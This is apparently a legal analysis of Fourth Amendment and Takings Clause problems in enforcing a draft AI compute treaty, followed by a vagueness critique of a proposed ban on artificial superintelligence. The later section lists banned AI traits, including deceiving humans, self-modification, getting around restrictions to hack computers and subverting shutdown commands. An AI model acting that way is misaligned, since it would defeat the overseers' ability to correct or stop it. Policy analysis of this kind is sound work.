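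An AI statute couldn't simply copy the exclusion for research data, because training code and logs may be the best evidence of an illegal run. Congress could let inspectors examine the code and logs on the company's machines but forbid copies from leaving the building. The 1998 Act similarly bars laboratories outside the United States from analyzing chemical samples. The takings clause would govern whether the owner could demand payment for the access.

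### A cluster in a house

Suppose the employee had reported 17 H100s in a colleague's basement, just over the limit for a covered chip cluster. The steps would be the same, but almost every one would be harder for the government.

The rules for routine inspections would not help inspectors search homes. Camara allows administrative warrants for homes, but the draft treaty requires every covered cluster to be in a declared facility. Inspectors would therefore have no reason to enter a house except to look for a violation, which suggests they would need a criminal warrant. The warrant exception for closely regulated businesses also does not cover living quarters. In Anobile v. Pelligrino, a 2002 case about a harness racing track, the federal appeals court in New York allowed warrantless searches of the barns but not of the dormitory rooms where workers slept.

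The government would also struggle to collect evidence from outside. Seventeen H100s can draw about 12 kilowatts, roughly ten times what an average American household uses, and almost all of that becomes heat. But in Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Supreme Court held that agents conducted a search when they aimed a thermal camera at a house to detect marijuana lamps. They needed a warrant even though the camera showed only that part of the house was warm.

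United States v. Karo (1984) would also limit a requirement that chips report their locations to the government. Drug agents had hidden a radio beeper in a can of ether and used it to learn that the can was inside a private house. The Court held that this was a search. A signal from a chip in a basement would raise the same objection, at least when the government used it to find out what was in the house. A buyer who knew that the chip reported its location would have a weaker complaint than Karo, who did not know about the beeper.

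Sales records would be the government's best evidence, since a seller can show what it shipped and where. But owning 16 or fewer H100s would remain legal, so an invoice for ten would not establish probable cause. Agents would need to show that the owner had bought more elsewhere or had connected these chips to someone else's. A very small cluster in a home could easily escape detection, but it would be too slow for a large training run.

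### Monitoring without entry

Under Article VII of the draft treaty, most verification would rely on cameras, sensors and records from the companies that run the chips rather than on in-person inspections. Scher and colleagues would also monitor power consumption to find hidden chips. The Fourth Amendment applies to only some of these methods, depending on where the information comes from and how much it reveals.

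Some monitoring from a distance is clearly legal. In Dow Chemical v. United States (1986), the Supreme Court held that environmental officials had not searched a large chemical plant when they photographed it from an airplane. The Open Skies treaty, negotiated in the same period, would have let foreign aircraft photograph American territory, and Koplow (1991), in *Back to the Future and Up to the Sky*, concluded that such a treaty could be constitutional with certain limits. Satellite images of a data center's cooling towers would be less intrusive than the photographs in Dow, and Kyllo's protection applies to homes rather than industrial roofs.

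Whether inspectors need a warrant for business records is a harder question. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to a customer's bank records in United States v. Miller (1976) and to the telephone numbers a man dialed in Smith v. Maryland (1979). On that view, a cloud company could tell the government, without a warrant, who rents its chips.

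In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to phone location records. The FBI had obtained months of these records to place Timothy Carpenter near a series of robberies. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining at least seven days of them was a search, because they reveal so much about a person's life and people don't really choose to share them.

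The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union got a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of it. Google's records placed Okello Chatrie there, and he argued that obtaining them was a search and that the warrant was invalid. The government replied that he had chosen to turn on the location feature, and that two hours of data were too little to count as a search.

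The Court ruled for Chatrie on the first point, six to three, and left the question of the warrant to the lower court. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that even brief location data can show a visit to a clinic or a lawyer. She compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have asked whether the records were Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", as the amendment puts it.

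*Chatrie* would help customers of AI companies most. Millions of people discuss their health, work and marriages with chatbots, and their messages resemble emails more than bank records. If the agency read the messages passing through a cluster to check that the chips were only answering questions, each user could claim that the government had searched private correspondence. Measuring power use or network traffic would reveal much less, so an agency that wanted to avoid this dispute would use those methods where it could.

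A company that rents thousands of chips would have a weaker claim to keep the rental itself private. Kagan's reasoning concerned the ordinary things people do on their phones, and a training contract doesn't expose anyone's movements or friendships. In California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), the Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions, and Congress could probably make cloud companies report large rentals in the same way. The customer's code, data and model weights, however, resemble the documents in Kagan's comparison, and Gorsuch would probably call them papers or effects. The government should expect to need a warrant or the customer's valid consent to obtain them.

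Under one method in Article VII, inspectors would rerun a company's declared work at the agency's own facility to check that the declaration was true. They would need a copy of the code and at least some of the data. For a cluster already in a declared site, Congress might defend this as part of a closely regulated scheme, but copying a company's most valuable files goes well beyond looking through a junkyard's records.

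Collecting electricity data would raise fewer Fourth Amendment problems for data centers than for homes. In Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville (2018), the federal appeals court in Chicago considered electric meters that recorded a household's use every 15 minutes. It held that collecting the readings was a search, because they could show when people were home and which appliances they ran. But it found the search reasonable, since the city wanted the data to manage its electric grid and not to prosecute anyone. A data center's readings would not reveal a family's routine. The utility also already knows the building's total electricity use, so a court would probably treat the utility's bills like the bank records in United States v. Miller.

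Devices on the chips would need firmer authority. In United States v. Jones (2012), the Court held that attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car was a search because the government physically intruded on his property to get information. If the government made a company fit a sensor to its chips, the company could raise the same objection. Article VII also offers a way to verify compliance that may avoid a search. The agency could limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would leave them able to run existing models but make large training runs impractical. This limit would restrict what the machine can do without collecting information, so the owner's complaint would be about the lost value of the chips.

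### Consent as the price of a license

Congress could also make consent to inspection a condition of a license to own or operate a covered chip cluster. The Supreme Court left room for this in See, saying it did not question licensing programs that require an inspection before a business opens.

United States v. Biswell (1972) supports inspections after the license is issued. A federal agent inspected a pawnshop owner's locked gun storeroom without a warrant and found two sawed-off rifles. The Court upheld the search, reasoning that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows his records and guns will be subject to inspection. But in Barlow's the Court refused to treat every employer as having consented just by going into business. A license seems to count as consent only when the business is closely regulated or the inspection fits the activity the license allows.

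An AI license that let inspectors count the chips, check the sensors and read the cluster's computing logs would probably meet that standard, but not if it also let them search executives' phones or an engineer's home. In the racetrack case, the workers had signed license applications agreeing to searches, and the court still refused to treat their signatures as valid consent to searches of their rooms.

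Companies that already owned large clusters when the treaty took effect would have a stronger objection than new buyers. The gun dealer in *Biswell* knew the rules before he entered the trade, while these companies would have to accept inspections within 120 days or give up equipment they had bought legally. Congress could make the choice more voluntary by offering to buy the chips of any owner who didn't want a license. The declarations that owners would have to file about their chips raise a separate question about self-incrimination.

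Licensing would make inspections of declared clusters much simpler, since the agency could visit or monitor them continuously without asking a judge each time. It would not help with undeclared sites, such as a warehouse in Ohio whose owner never applied for a license. To inspect those sites within 24 hours, the government would still need a judge on call and an affidavit strong enough to get a warrant.

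## The takings cases: when the government must pay

The draft treaty calls for counting AI chips, moving them, slowing them down, switching them off and in some cases destroying them. Their owners would object under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause.

The Takings Clause usually leaves a measure in force but requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes. In First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles (1987), the Supreme Court explained that the clause secures payment when an otherwise proper government act amounts to a taking. In Knick v. Township of Scott (2019), the Court added that judges will generally not block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterward.

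Courts can still block a seizure that serves no public purpose, but they define public purpose broadly. In Kelo v. City of New London (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take homes for a private redevelopment plan. Courts can also block a seizure that no law authorizes. President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court upheld an order ending the seizure because Congress had never given him that power. A president who seized chips under an executive agreement, without a statute, would risk the same result.

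### Bans on using or selling property

Owners have mostly lost when the government banned a use of their property without taking possession of it. Peter Mugler had built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, a few years before the state prohibited brewing in 1881. The building was worth about $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else. In Mugler v. Kansas (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing. He still owned the building and could use it for any lawful purpose, and the legislature could forbid a use it considered harmful to the public.

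National prohibition produced similar cases. In November 1918 Congress banned the sale of whiskey for drinking as a war measure, and distillers with full warehouses sued. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for a unanimous Court in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919) that the government had not appropriated the whiskey, because the owners had seven months and nine days to sell it and could still export it. Jacob Ruppert, a New York brewer, got no such period when Congress extended the wartime ban to weak beer in October 1919, but he also lost, five to four. The draft treaty's 120 days for consolidating chips would therefore help the government's case, though *Ruppert* suggests that the government could win without a grace period.

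The closest precedent for switching off chips is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines that it considered nonessential to shut down within 60 days. It hoped the miners would move to copper mines and the owners would sell those mines their scarce machinery. Small mines were exempt. The order lasted until June 1945, and the companies sued for their losses. By the government's estimate, it would have owed $30 million to $60 million if they had won.

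Justice Harold Burton wrote for the majority that the board had made a reasonable wartime decision and that the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment. The majority reached this result even though it conceded that disappointingly few gold miners had moved to other metal mines. A chip owner would therefore gain little by showing that a treaty restriction had worked badly. Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought that payment should not depend on whether officials had raised a flag over the mines. Officials had raised flags over the coal mines that the government took over in 1943 to prevent a strike, and the Court required payment in that case.

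In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a ban on sales under laws that protect eagles and migratory birds. One was the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, the law upheld in *Missouri v. Holland*, which by then carried out treaties with Britain, Mexico and Japan. Dealers in Native American artifacts owned pieces with feathers collected before the laws applied. They could keep and transport the pieces but could not sell them. The dealers argued that Congress could have protected birds by requiring proof of an artifact's age. Justice William Brennan answered that nobody can reliably tell an old feather from a new one, and that Congress could choose the method it found most effective.

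No justice thought the government owed the dealers money. The rules did not make them surrender their artifacts, and Brennan noted that they might still earn something by charging admission to see them. The same reasoning would let Congress apply a training cap to chips that companies bought before the treaty, since an old chip can do prohibited work as well as a new one.

### Penn Central and Lucas

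Courts judge most restrictions on property under Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories above it, and the city refused because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court ruled for the city, six to three. It considered how much the rule cost the owner, how far it upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. Courts more readily find a taking when the government physically invades property than when it applies a general rule that spreads burdens and benefits.

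Penn Central set no percentage of lost value at which the government must pay, and courts have denied payment to owners with very large losses. In Hadacheck v. Sebastian (1915), which the Penn Central majority cited with approval, a Los Angeles ordinance against brickmaking cut the value of a man's land from about $800,000 to $60,000. Courts also measure the loss against the property as a whole, so a company could not treat the right to train large models as separate property that the government had taken completely.

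Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992) gives owners a stronger rule. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state then barred him from building on them. The Court held that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already forbade that use. But the case is a weak precedent for chip owners, because Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that owners of personal property (movable goods) should know that a new regulation might make their goods worthless.

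A case about oil barges is closer to their situation. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress required shipping companies to phase out single-hull tank vessels, and a barge company called Maritrans sued. In 2003 the Federal Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears takings appeals, ruled against Maritrans, partly because the barges at issue had lost only about 13 percent of their value. A chip owner would have to show a much larger loss, but could also argue that a deadline of three or four months is harsher than the many years Congress gave barge owners.

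### Seizing goods, entering buildings and taking secrets

The rules are stricter when the government takes possession of property. Under a program meant to support raisin prices, the Agriculture Department required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government. The government sold these raisins or gave them away, and returned any profit to the growers. Marvin and Laura Horne, raisin farmers in California, refused to hand over 47 percent of one year's crop and 30 percent of the next. The department fined them the value of the raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty of more than $200,000.

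Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015) summarizes the Supreme Court's holding in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015) that physically seizing movable goods is automatically a taking, as it is with land. Legal Planet's *Breaking News* (2015) reports that only Justice Sonia Sotomayor rejected this conclusion. Justices Breyer, Ginsburg and Kagan agreed that there was a taking but disagreed with the majority about how the Court should resolve the question of payment, so the vote on that point was five to four.

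Two other parts of the ruling would help chip owners. The Court held that the Hornes' right to a share of any profit did not make the program a mere regulation. According to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it also held that the government could not make growers give up raisins without payment as a condition of selling the rest in interstate commerce. Congress therefore probably could not make a company surrender 200 chips without payment as a condition of operating another 800.

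Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that a limit on production might cost a grower as much as a seizure, yet would get more lenient review. Drafters of an AI statute can therefore reduce the cost of the program by leaving chips in their owners' hands, though the distinction may seem arbitrary.

Inspections raise a related problem, because owners also have a right to keep people out. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Court held, six to three, that a California rule letting union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was automatically a taking, even though the organizers came and went. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion set out exceptions. A search that is lawful under the Fourth Amendment is not a taking, so an owner could not claim payment because inspectors had entered with a valid warrant. The government may also require access for health and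 safety inspections as a condition of a permit or license, if the access is related to the risk and roughly proportional to it.

The exception would cover regular visits to a licensed chip cluster, and probably resident inspectors. Nuclear power plants already have resident inspectors, and federal rules require the operators to give them rent-free office space. Cameras and sensors owned by the treaty's agency are more likely to count as takings. In Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp. (1982), New York had required landlords to accept cable television equipment, and Jean Loretto found a cable and two small boxes on her roof. The Court held that any permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small. The state had set the usual payment at one dollar, so a similar ruling might cost the government little. Congress could further reduce the risk by requiring companies to buy and own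 the sensors, since the Court distinguished such rules from New York's.

For AI companies, the information inside a cluster may be worth more than the building. The leading case on taking such information is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co. (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety data for its pesticides, and it had to submit the data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell them. Federal law let the agency use the data when it reviewed competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them that way, so disclosing them or letting rivals use them can be a taking.

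The outcome depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute guaranteed the confidentiality of designated trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in that period could be a taking. Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy for data submitted earlier, when the law gave no such guarantee, or later, when companies knew from the statute what the agency would do with their data. The Court regarded submission after 1978 as a voluntary exchange for permission to sell pesticides.

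In *Horne*, Roberts limited this reasoning to dangerous products, writing that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." The government would have to persuade a court that large training runs are dangerous in the way pesticides are, which is one more reason for Congress to put evidence of danger in the statute.

### What happens when an international agreement requires the taking

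In Seery v. United States, the government argued that an international agreement had ended an American's claim for compensation. Maria Jeritza Seery owned a villa in Austria, which the U.S. Army used from 1945 to 1947 as a rest center for officers. When she returned in 1948, she found the house damaged and most of her furnishings gone. She sued, and the government answered that it had paid Austria about 308 million schillings (roughly $15 million) in 1947 and that Austria had agreed to settle all such claims.

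In *Seery v. United States* (1955), Judge Joseph Madden of the Court of Claims rejected that defense. He wrote that an executive agreement, which the Constitution doesn't mention, "cannot impair Constitutional rights". He left open whether a treaty with the Senate's consent could do so. Two years later, Justice Black concluded in his plurality opinion in *Reid* that it could not.

In the Court of Claims' 1958 decision in *Seery v. United States*, Madden concluded that most of the missing valuables had probably disappeared before the Army arrived, and he awarded Seery only $11,000. She had no reliable record of what the Army had received, and the Army had made no official inventory when it moved in. Chip owners would have better evidence, because the draft treaty requires a register of their chips.

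Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981) arose from the agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran. The United States promised to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company with an unpaid bill for work on Iranian nuclear sites, argued that the government had taken its claim. The Supreme Court upheld the president's action and said it was too early to decide whether there had been a taking, but that the company must be able to sue for compensation if there had been.

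A statute bars the federal claims court from hearing cases that depend on a treaty, which gave the government a possible defense. Government lawyers conceded that the statute did not apply, and the Court agreed. A chip owner's claim would likewise rest on the Fifth Amendment, and the treaty would matter only as the reason the government acted.

The company lost part of its case. It had obtained court orders tying up Iranian assets under a government license that officials could revoke at any time, so the Court held that the orders were not property that would support a claim for compensation. Congress could use this rule for permits under an AI statute. If each permit to run a large cluster were revocable from the start, its holder could hardly demand payment for losing the permit, though it would still own the chips.

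The greatest danger to owners is a law that stops courts from hearing their claims. Madden thought that Congress could probably defeat a right to compensation by withdrawing the government's consent to be sued. Something similar happened to the people of the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons from 1946 to 1958. A 1983 settlement between the two governments created a $150 million fund and, as the Justice Department told the Supreme Court, removed the claims from American courts. The Federal Circuit accepted this in 1988, saying it was too early to assume that the fund would be inadequate. A tribunal later awarded the people of Bikini Atoll more than $563 million, of which the fund could pay only a small fraction. In 2009 the Federal Circuit again held that American courts could not hear their case.

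Congress would have to be explicit to bar chip owners from suing for compensation. In the Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases (1974), the Supreme Court held that a statute that says nothing about compensation suits leaves them available. A statute that barred these suits and provided no other compensation would also invite an injunction, because judges decline to block takings on the assumption that owners can be compensated.

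### A company with 1,000 chips

Suppose an American company owns 1,000 H100-equivalent chips in its own building. The treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 such chips, so the company's chips cost about $31.25 million. At the draft's peak speed for an H100, the cluster could reach the 10^24 cap in about 12 days and the post-training cap of 10^23 in about 28 hours.

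The training cap alone would probably not be a taking. The company could still run existing models, train smaller ones and sell its chips to other buyers in treaty countries, where the draft presumes approval. If the cap halved the chips' value to about $15.6 million, the company would still lose a smaller share than Mugler did. Its best argument is that it bought the chips to train large models when that was legal. A company that bought them after the Senate consented to the treaty could not make that argument.

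An order to switch the chips off would be a closer case. Article VII could require it even if the owner has done nothing wrong. *Central Eureka* favors the government, but gold stays in the ground while a mine is closed, whereas chips lose value every month. If chips lasted five years and lost value evenly, an order lasting about 32 months, as in *Central Eureka*, would destroy more than half their value. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building as automatically a taking, but it counted the length of a delay as one factor. A company would probably lose a claim over a pause of a few weeks but might win one over an indefinite pause.

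Whether relocation is a taking depends on who controls the chips afterward. If the agency approves the company's own building as a site, the chips stay where they are. If the company must ship its chips to another commercial data center but keeps control of them there, a court would probably treat the expense as a cost of regulation. If the government put the chips in its own facility and decided who could use them, that would be a taking under *Horne*, even if the company kept legal title. At the same rate of depreciation, a year of government use would be worth at least $6.25 million.

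Payment would not cover everything the company lost in the move. In Mitchell v. United States (1925), the Army had taken land in Maryland where a family grew corn for its canning business. The Supreme Court let the family recover the value of the land but nothing for the business, because the government had neither taken the business nor meant to. An AI company could likewise recover the value of its chips but not the value of the customers who left while its service was down.

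An order to destroy working chips would probably be a taking if the company had obeyed the law. The draft treaty doesn't order general destruction, but two provisions could lead to it. Article XI lets the Executive Council respond to a violation by requiring a country to give up AI hardware, which might include hardware owned by companies that had no part in the violation. Article XV requires a country that withdraws to send its covered clusters away or make them permanently inoperable. The treaty's commentary cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the ships to be scrapped, but those were government-owned warships.

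The government would have some precedents for refusing to pay. In Miller v. Schoene (1928), the Court let Virginia order the destruction of cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to apple orchards, without paying for the trees. In United States v. Caltex (1952), it denied compensation for oil terminals in Manila that the Army had blown up as Japanese forces approached. In 2021 the Federal Circuit rejected claims from owners of bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, after a federal rule required them to destroy the devices or turn them in.

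None of these cases fits well. The cedars were spreading disease to the orchards, but the company's chips harm nobody while they sit in a monitored building. The *Caltex* rule covers battlefield emergencies. It might excuse destroying a cluster that was running a system out of human control, but not a program of destruction planned months ahead. The bump stock owners lost because the court thought an older ban on machine guns had already limited their property rights. No comparable law forbade owning AI chips when the company bought them.

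The amount would depend on the order in which the government acted. If it destroyed the chips when they were new and before any cap took effect, it would owe about $31.25 million. If the chips were two years old, they would be worth $18.75 million under the same assumptions. If the training cap had meanwhile cut the price of used chips by 40 percent, the government would offer $11.25 million.

The government would support the lower figure with United States v. Commodities Trading Corp. (1950). The Army had requisitioned pepper during the Second World War, and the Court set the payment at the legal ceiling price, which was lower than the owner thought the pepper was worth. The company would answer that the cap and the destruction were parts of one program. Courts generally ignore price changes caused by the government's own project, so that the government cannot lower the value of property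 and then buy it at the lower price. A judge would have to decide whether Congress had planned the destruction when it adopted the cap.

### The model and its code

The draft treaty does not require companies to delete their existing models, but Congress might order it for especially capable ones. Deletion would destroy a model's value even if the government never took possession of it. A company could argue that this is a taking by citing Armstrong v. United States (1960). In that case, suppliers had claims, called liens, on unfinished Navy boats for materials they had provided, and the liens became worthless when the government took the boats. The Court held that destroying the value of the liens was a taking.

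Deleting a lawfully trained model would probably also be a taking if state law treated the weights as property. Trade secret law would usually protect them as property if the company kept them private. Compensation would be hard to set. Twelve days on the company's own chips is only part of a model's cost, which also includes data, staff and failed experiments. Few companies sell their models outright, so there is little market evidence of what one is worth.

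The government would owe nothing for deleting a model that a company trained in violation of the cap. Enforcing the law often means making people give up what they gained by breaking it. In a 2021 settlement, for example, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo storage company Everalbum, which it had accused of misleading users about face recognition, to delete the algorithms it had built with their photos. Dissolving a company as punishment raises separate questions.

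The government would usually not have to pay for code and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) that a company surrenders for new runs that need the agency's review. As in *Monsanto* after 1978, the company would know the terms when it started the run and would get permission in return. The terms would need to describe every use the agency might make of the material.

An order to hand over code written before the treaty would be more vulnerable to a takings claim, because the company would have developed it without any such terms and would get no new permission in exchange. The company would lose little if the agency only examined the code and kept it secret, but disclosure would destroy the secret. Article XIII lets the director-general share detailed information with the public when that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. In 2002 the federal appeals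 court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. A court could treat publication of training code similarly.

### Bringing the claim

The company would normally sue in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington under the Tucker Act. It would have six years from the taking to file, and a judge would decide the case without a jury. Appeals go to the Federal Circuit. If the company won, it would also receive interest from the date of the taking, and a standing federal fund for court judgments could pay the award without a new vote in Congress.

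The company would have to time its lawsuits carefully. In a takings claim, it would accept that the government acted lawfully, but in a First Amendment challenge to the same rule it would argue the opposite, and it would have to bring that challenge in an ordinary federal court. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while another suit based on substantially the same facts is pending elsewhere, so a company that first tried to overturn the training cap could use up much of the six years it has to file a takings claim.

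Foreign owners have the same right as Americans to compensation for property taken in the United States. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the government had taken over a Russian company's contracts for ships under construction in America during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the United States owed full value, whether or not Russia would have paid an American in the same position. A separate statute generally lets foreigners sue in the claims court only if their own governments allow similar suits by Americans.

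Owners would also need to show that the United States, and not only an international agency, had taken their property. In 1987 the Federal Circuit ruled against landowners on Lake Superior whose shoreline had eroded, because a joint American and Canadian commission had regulated the water level. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 addresses this problem by letting owners sue the United States for takings by the treaty organization's inspectors, after a year's notice. An AI statute without a similar clause could leave a company with no one to sue if a foreign inspector leaked its code.

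Congress might offer to buy chips at a fixed price to avoid such suits, but owners could probably refuse. In the Whitney Benefits litigation, a 1977 federal law stopped a company from mining its coal in Wyoming and offered it rights on federal land in exchange for the coal. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1985), the Federal Circuit held that the exchange was optional and the company could sue for money. The company won about $60 million plus interest in 1989, twelve years after Congress passed the law. Chips would become obsolete in much less time, so many owners might accept a lower price if the government paid at once.

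## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: penalties and forced disclosure

Article IX of the draft treaty requires each country to impose penalties, so people who broke the treaty would face prosecution, while owners who obeyed it could ask the government for money. Congress would have to define the crimes and decide what companies and their employees must report. The closest existing model is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on September 23, 2026.

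According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would require a new federal AI department to work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence. The bill does not carry out any treaty.

### What the bill would forbid

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence, a term whose definition changed before the bill was introduced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The September 23 press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most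 domains. Under either version, a system also counts if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

A broader ban covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. In the libertarian magazine Reason on November 19, 2026, Del Schlangen quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside a company.

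The first trait is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. The others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors have also named subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous ability the bill would forbid.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' summary defines advanced systems as those trained on 10^25 or more operations, a threshold ten times the draft treaty's cap. The pause would begin immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems.

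Certain company decisionmakers, and individuals unconnected with a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they break the law recklessly, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Courts usually define recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove that defendants meant to build a banned system or knew that they had built one.

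The sponsors compare this sentence to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The federal penalty for taking part in making an atomic weapon is harsher, at least 25 years in prison, but it applies only to people who act knowingly.

Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property. The sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves a company and cancels its charter.

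The bill was still in committee in early November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) had described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors hoped to make it a priority if Democrats won both houses in the November elections. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

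After the elections, Casar began promoting a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract Republican votes. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wanted Congress to act before 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### Vagueness from Connally to Johnson

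The bill's definitions would have to satisfy the due process rule against vague criminal laws. In Connally v. General Construction Co. (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The Court reasoned that employers could not know which of several wages was current or where a locality ended.

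The rule also guards against arbitrary enforcement. A California law required people stopped by police on the street to give "credible and reliable" identification. San Diego police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in two years. In Kolender v. Lawson (1983), the Court struck down the law because it let each officer decide what was credible.

Courts accept some imprecision, especially when prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind. Boyce Motor Lines v. United States (1952) arose after a truck carrying a flammable chemical exploded in the Holland Tunnel. A federal rule required drivers of such cargo to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". The Court let the prosecution continue because the government had to show that the company knew of a safer practical route or willfully failed to look for one. Recklessness is a lower standard, so it would help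 the AI bill less.

The leading modern case is Johnson v. United States (2015). Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun illegally, and a statute raised the sentence to at least 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The definition named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government counted Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun as a violent felony.

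The Court struck down that final clause, with only Justice Samuel Alito dissenting. Justice Scalia, writing for six justices, found the clause too vague because judges had to both imagine what happens in the ordinary version of a crime and decide how much risk was enough. Four earlier Supreme Court cases had failed to produce a workable rule. He also rejected the argument that a vague law survives if it clearly covers some conduct.

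The phrase "could lead to" in the AI bill would be open to the same objection if the six traits were only examples. A jury would have to imagine how a present system might develop into a superintelligence, then decide how likely that development must be for the bill to apply. Judges could draw on real burglaries, but nobody has seen a superintelligence emerge. If the list is complete, the phrase matters much less, and the dispute would be about the wording of each trait.

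The government could also cite Scalia's statement that he did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. Jurors are judging a real event when the evidence shows that a particular model broke into a protected network, or how much a model improved a chemist's weapon design in a test.

A system's ability to deceive humans or modify its own functions is a weaker criterion, at least if the bill's wording is as broad as the summary in Roll Call, because poker programs bluff their opponents and many spam filters adjust themselves as they run. Superintelligence is also hard to define, because the definition would need to establish whether the system must outperform an average adult or the best expert, and who counts the domains in which it does so.

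### "Automate or greatly accelerate"

Laboratories already publish figures for the research trait. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. OpenAI reported in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

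In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the gain to the use of AI in research and development. In Reason, Schlangen accepts that it is debatable whether a doubling means research has "greatly" accelerated. But he argues that the word "automate" needs no adverb, so the bill would outlaw the systems that frontier laboratories have today. He cites a press release in which the bill's sponsors claim that models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

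The word "automate" is less clear than he suggests. If automating any part of AI research is enough, the ban covers software that searches for good training settings, which researchers used long before ChatGPT. If a system must automate the whole process, one at Anthropic's figure of 26 percent is well outside the ban. An executive deciding whether to keep a model running would not know which reading a prosecutor would choose, and the broader one could mean 20 years in prison.

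The published measurements add to the problem. Anthropic reports a share of its work, OpenAI reports the length of a task, and METR reports a rate of improvement, so a laboratory could look dangerous on one measure and ordinary on another.

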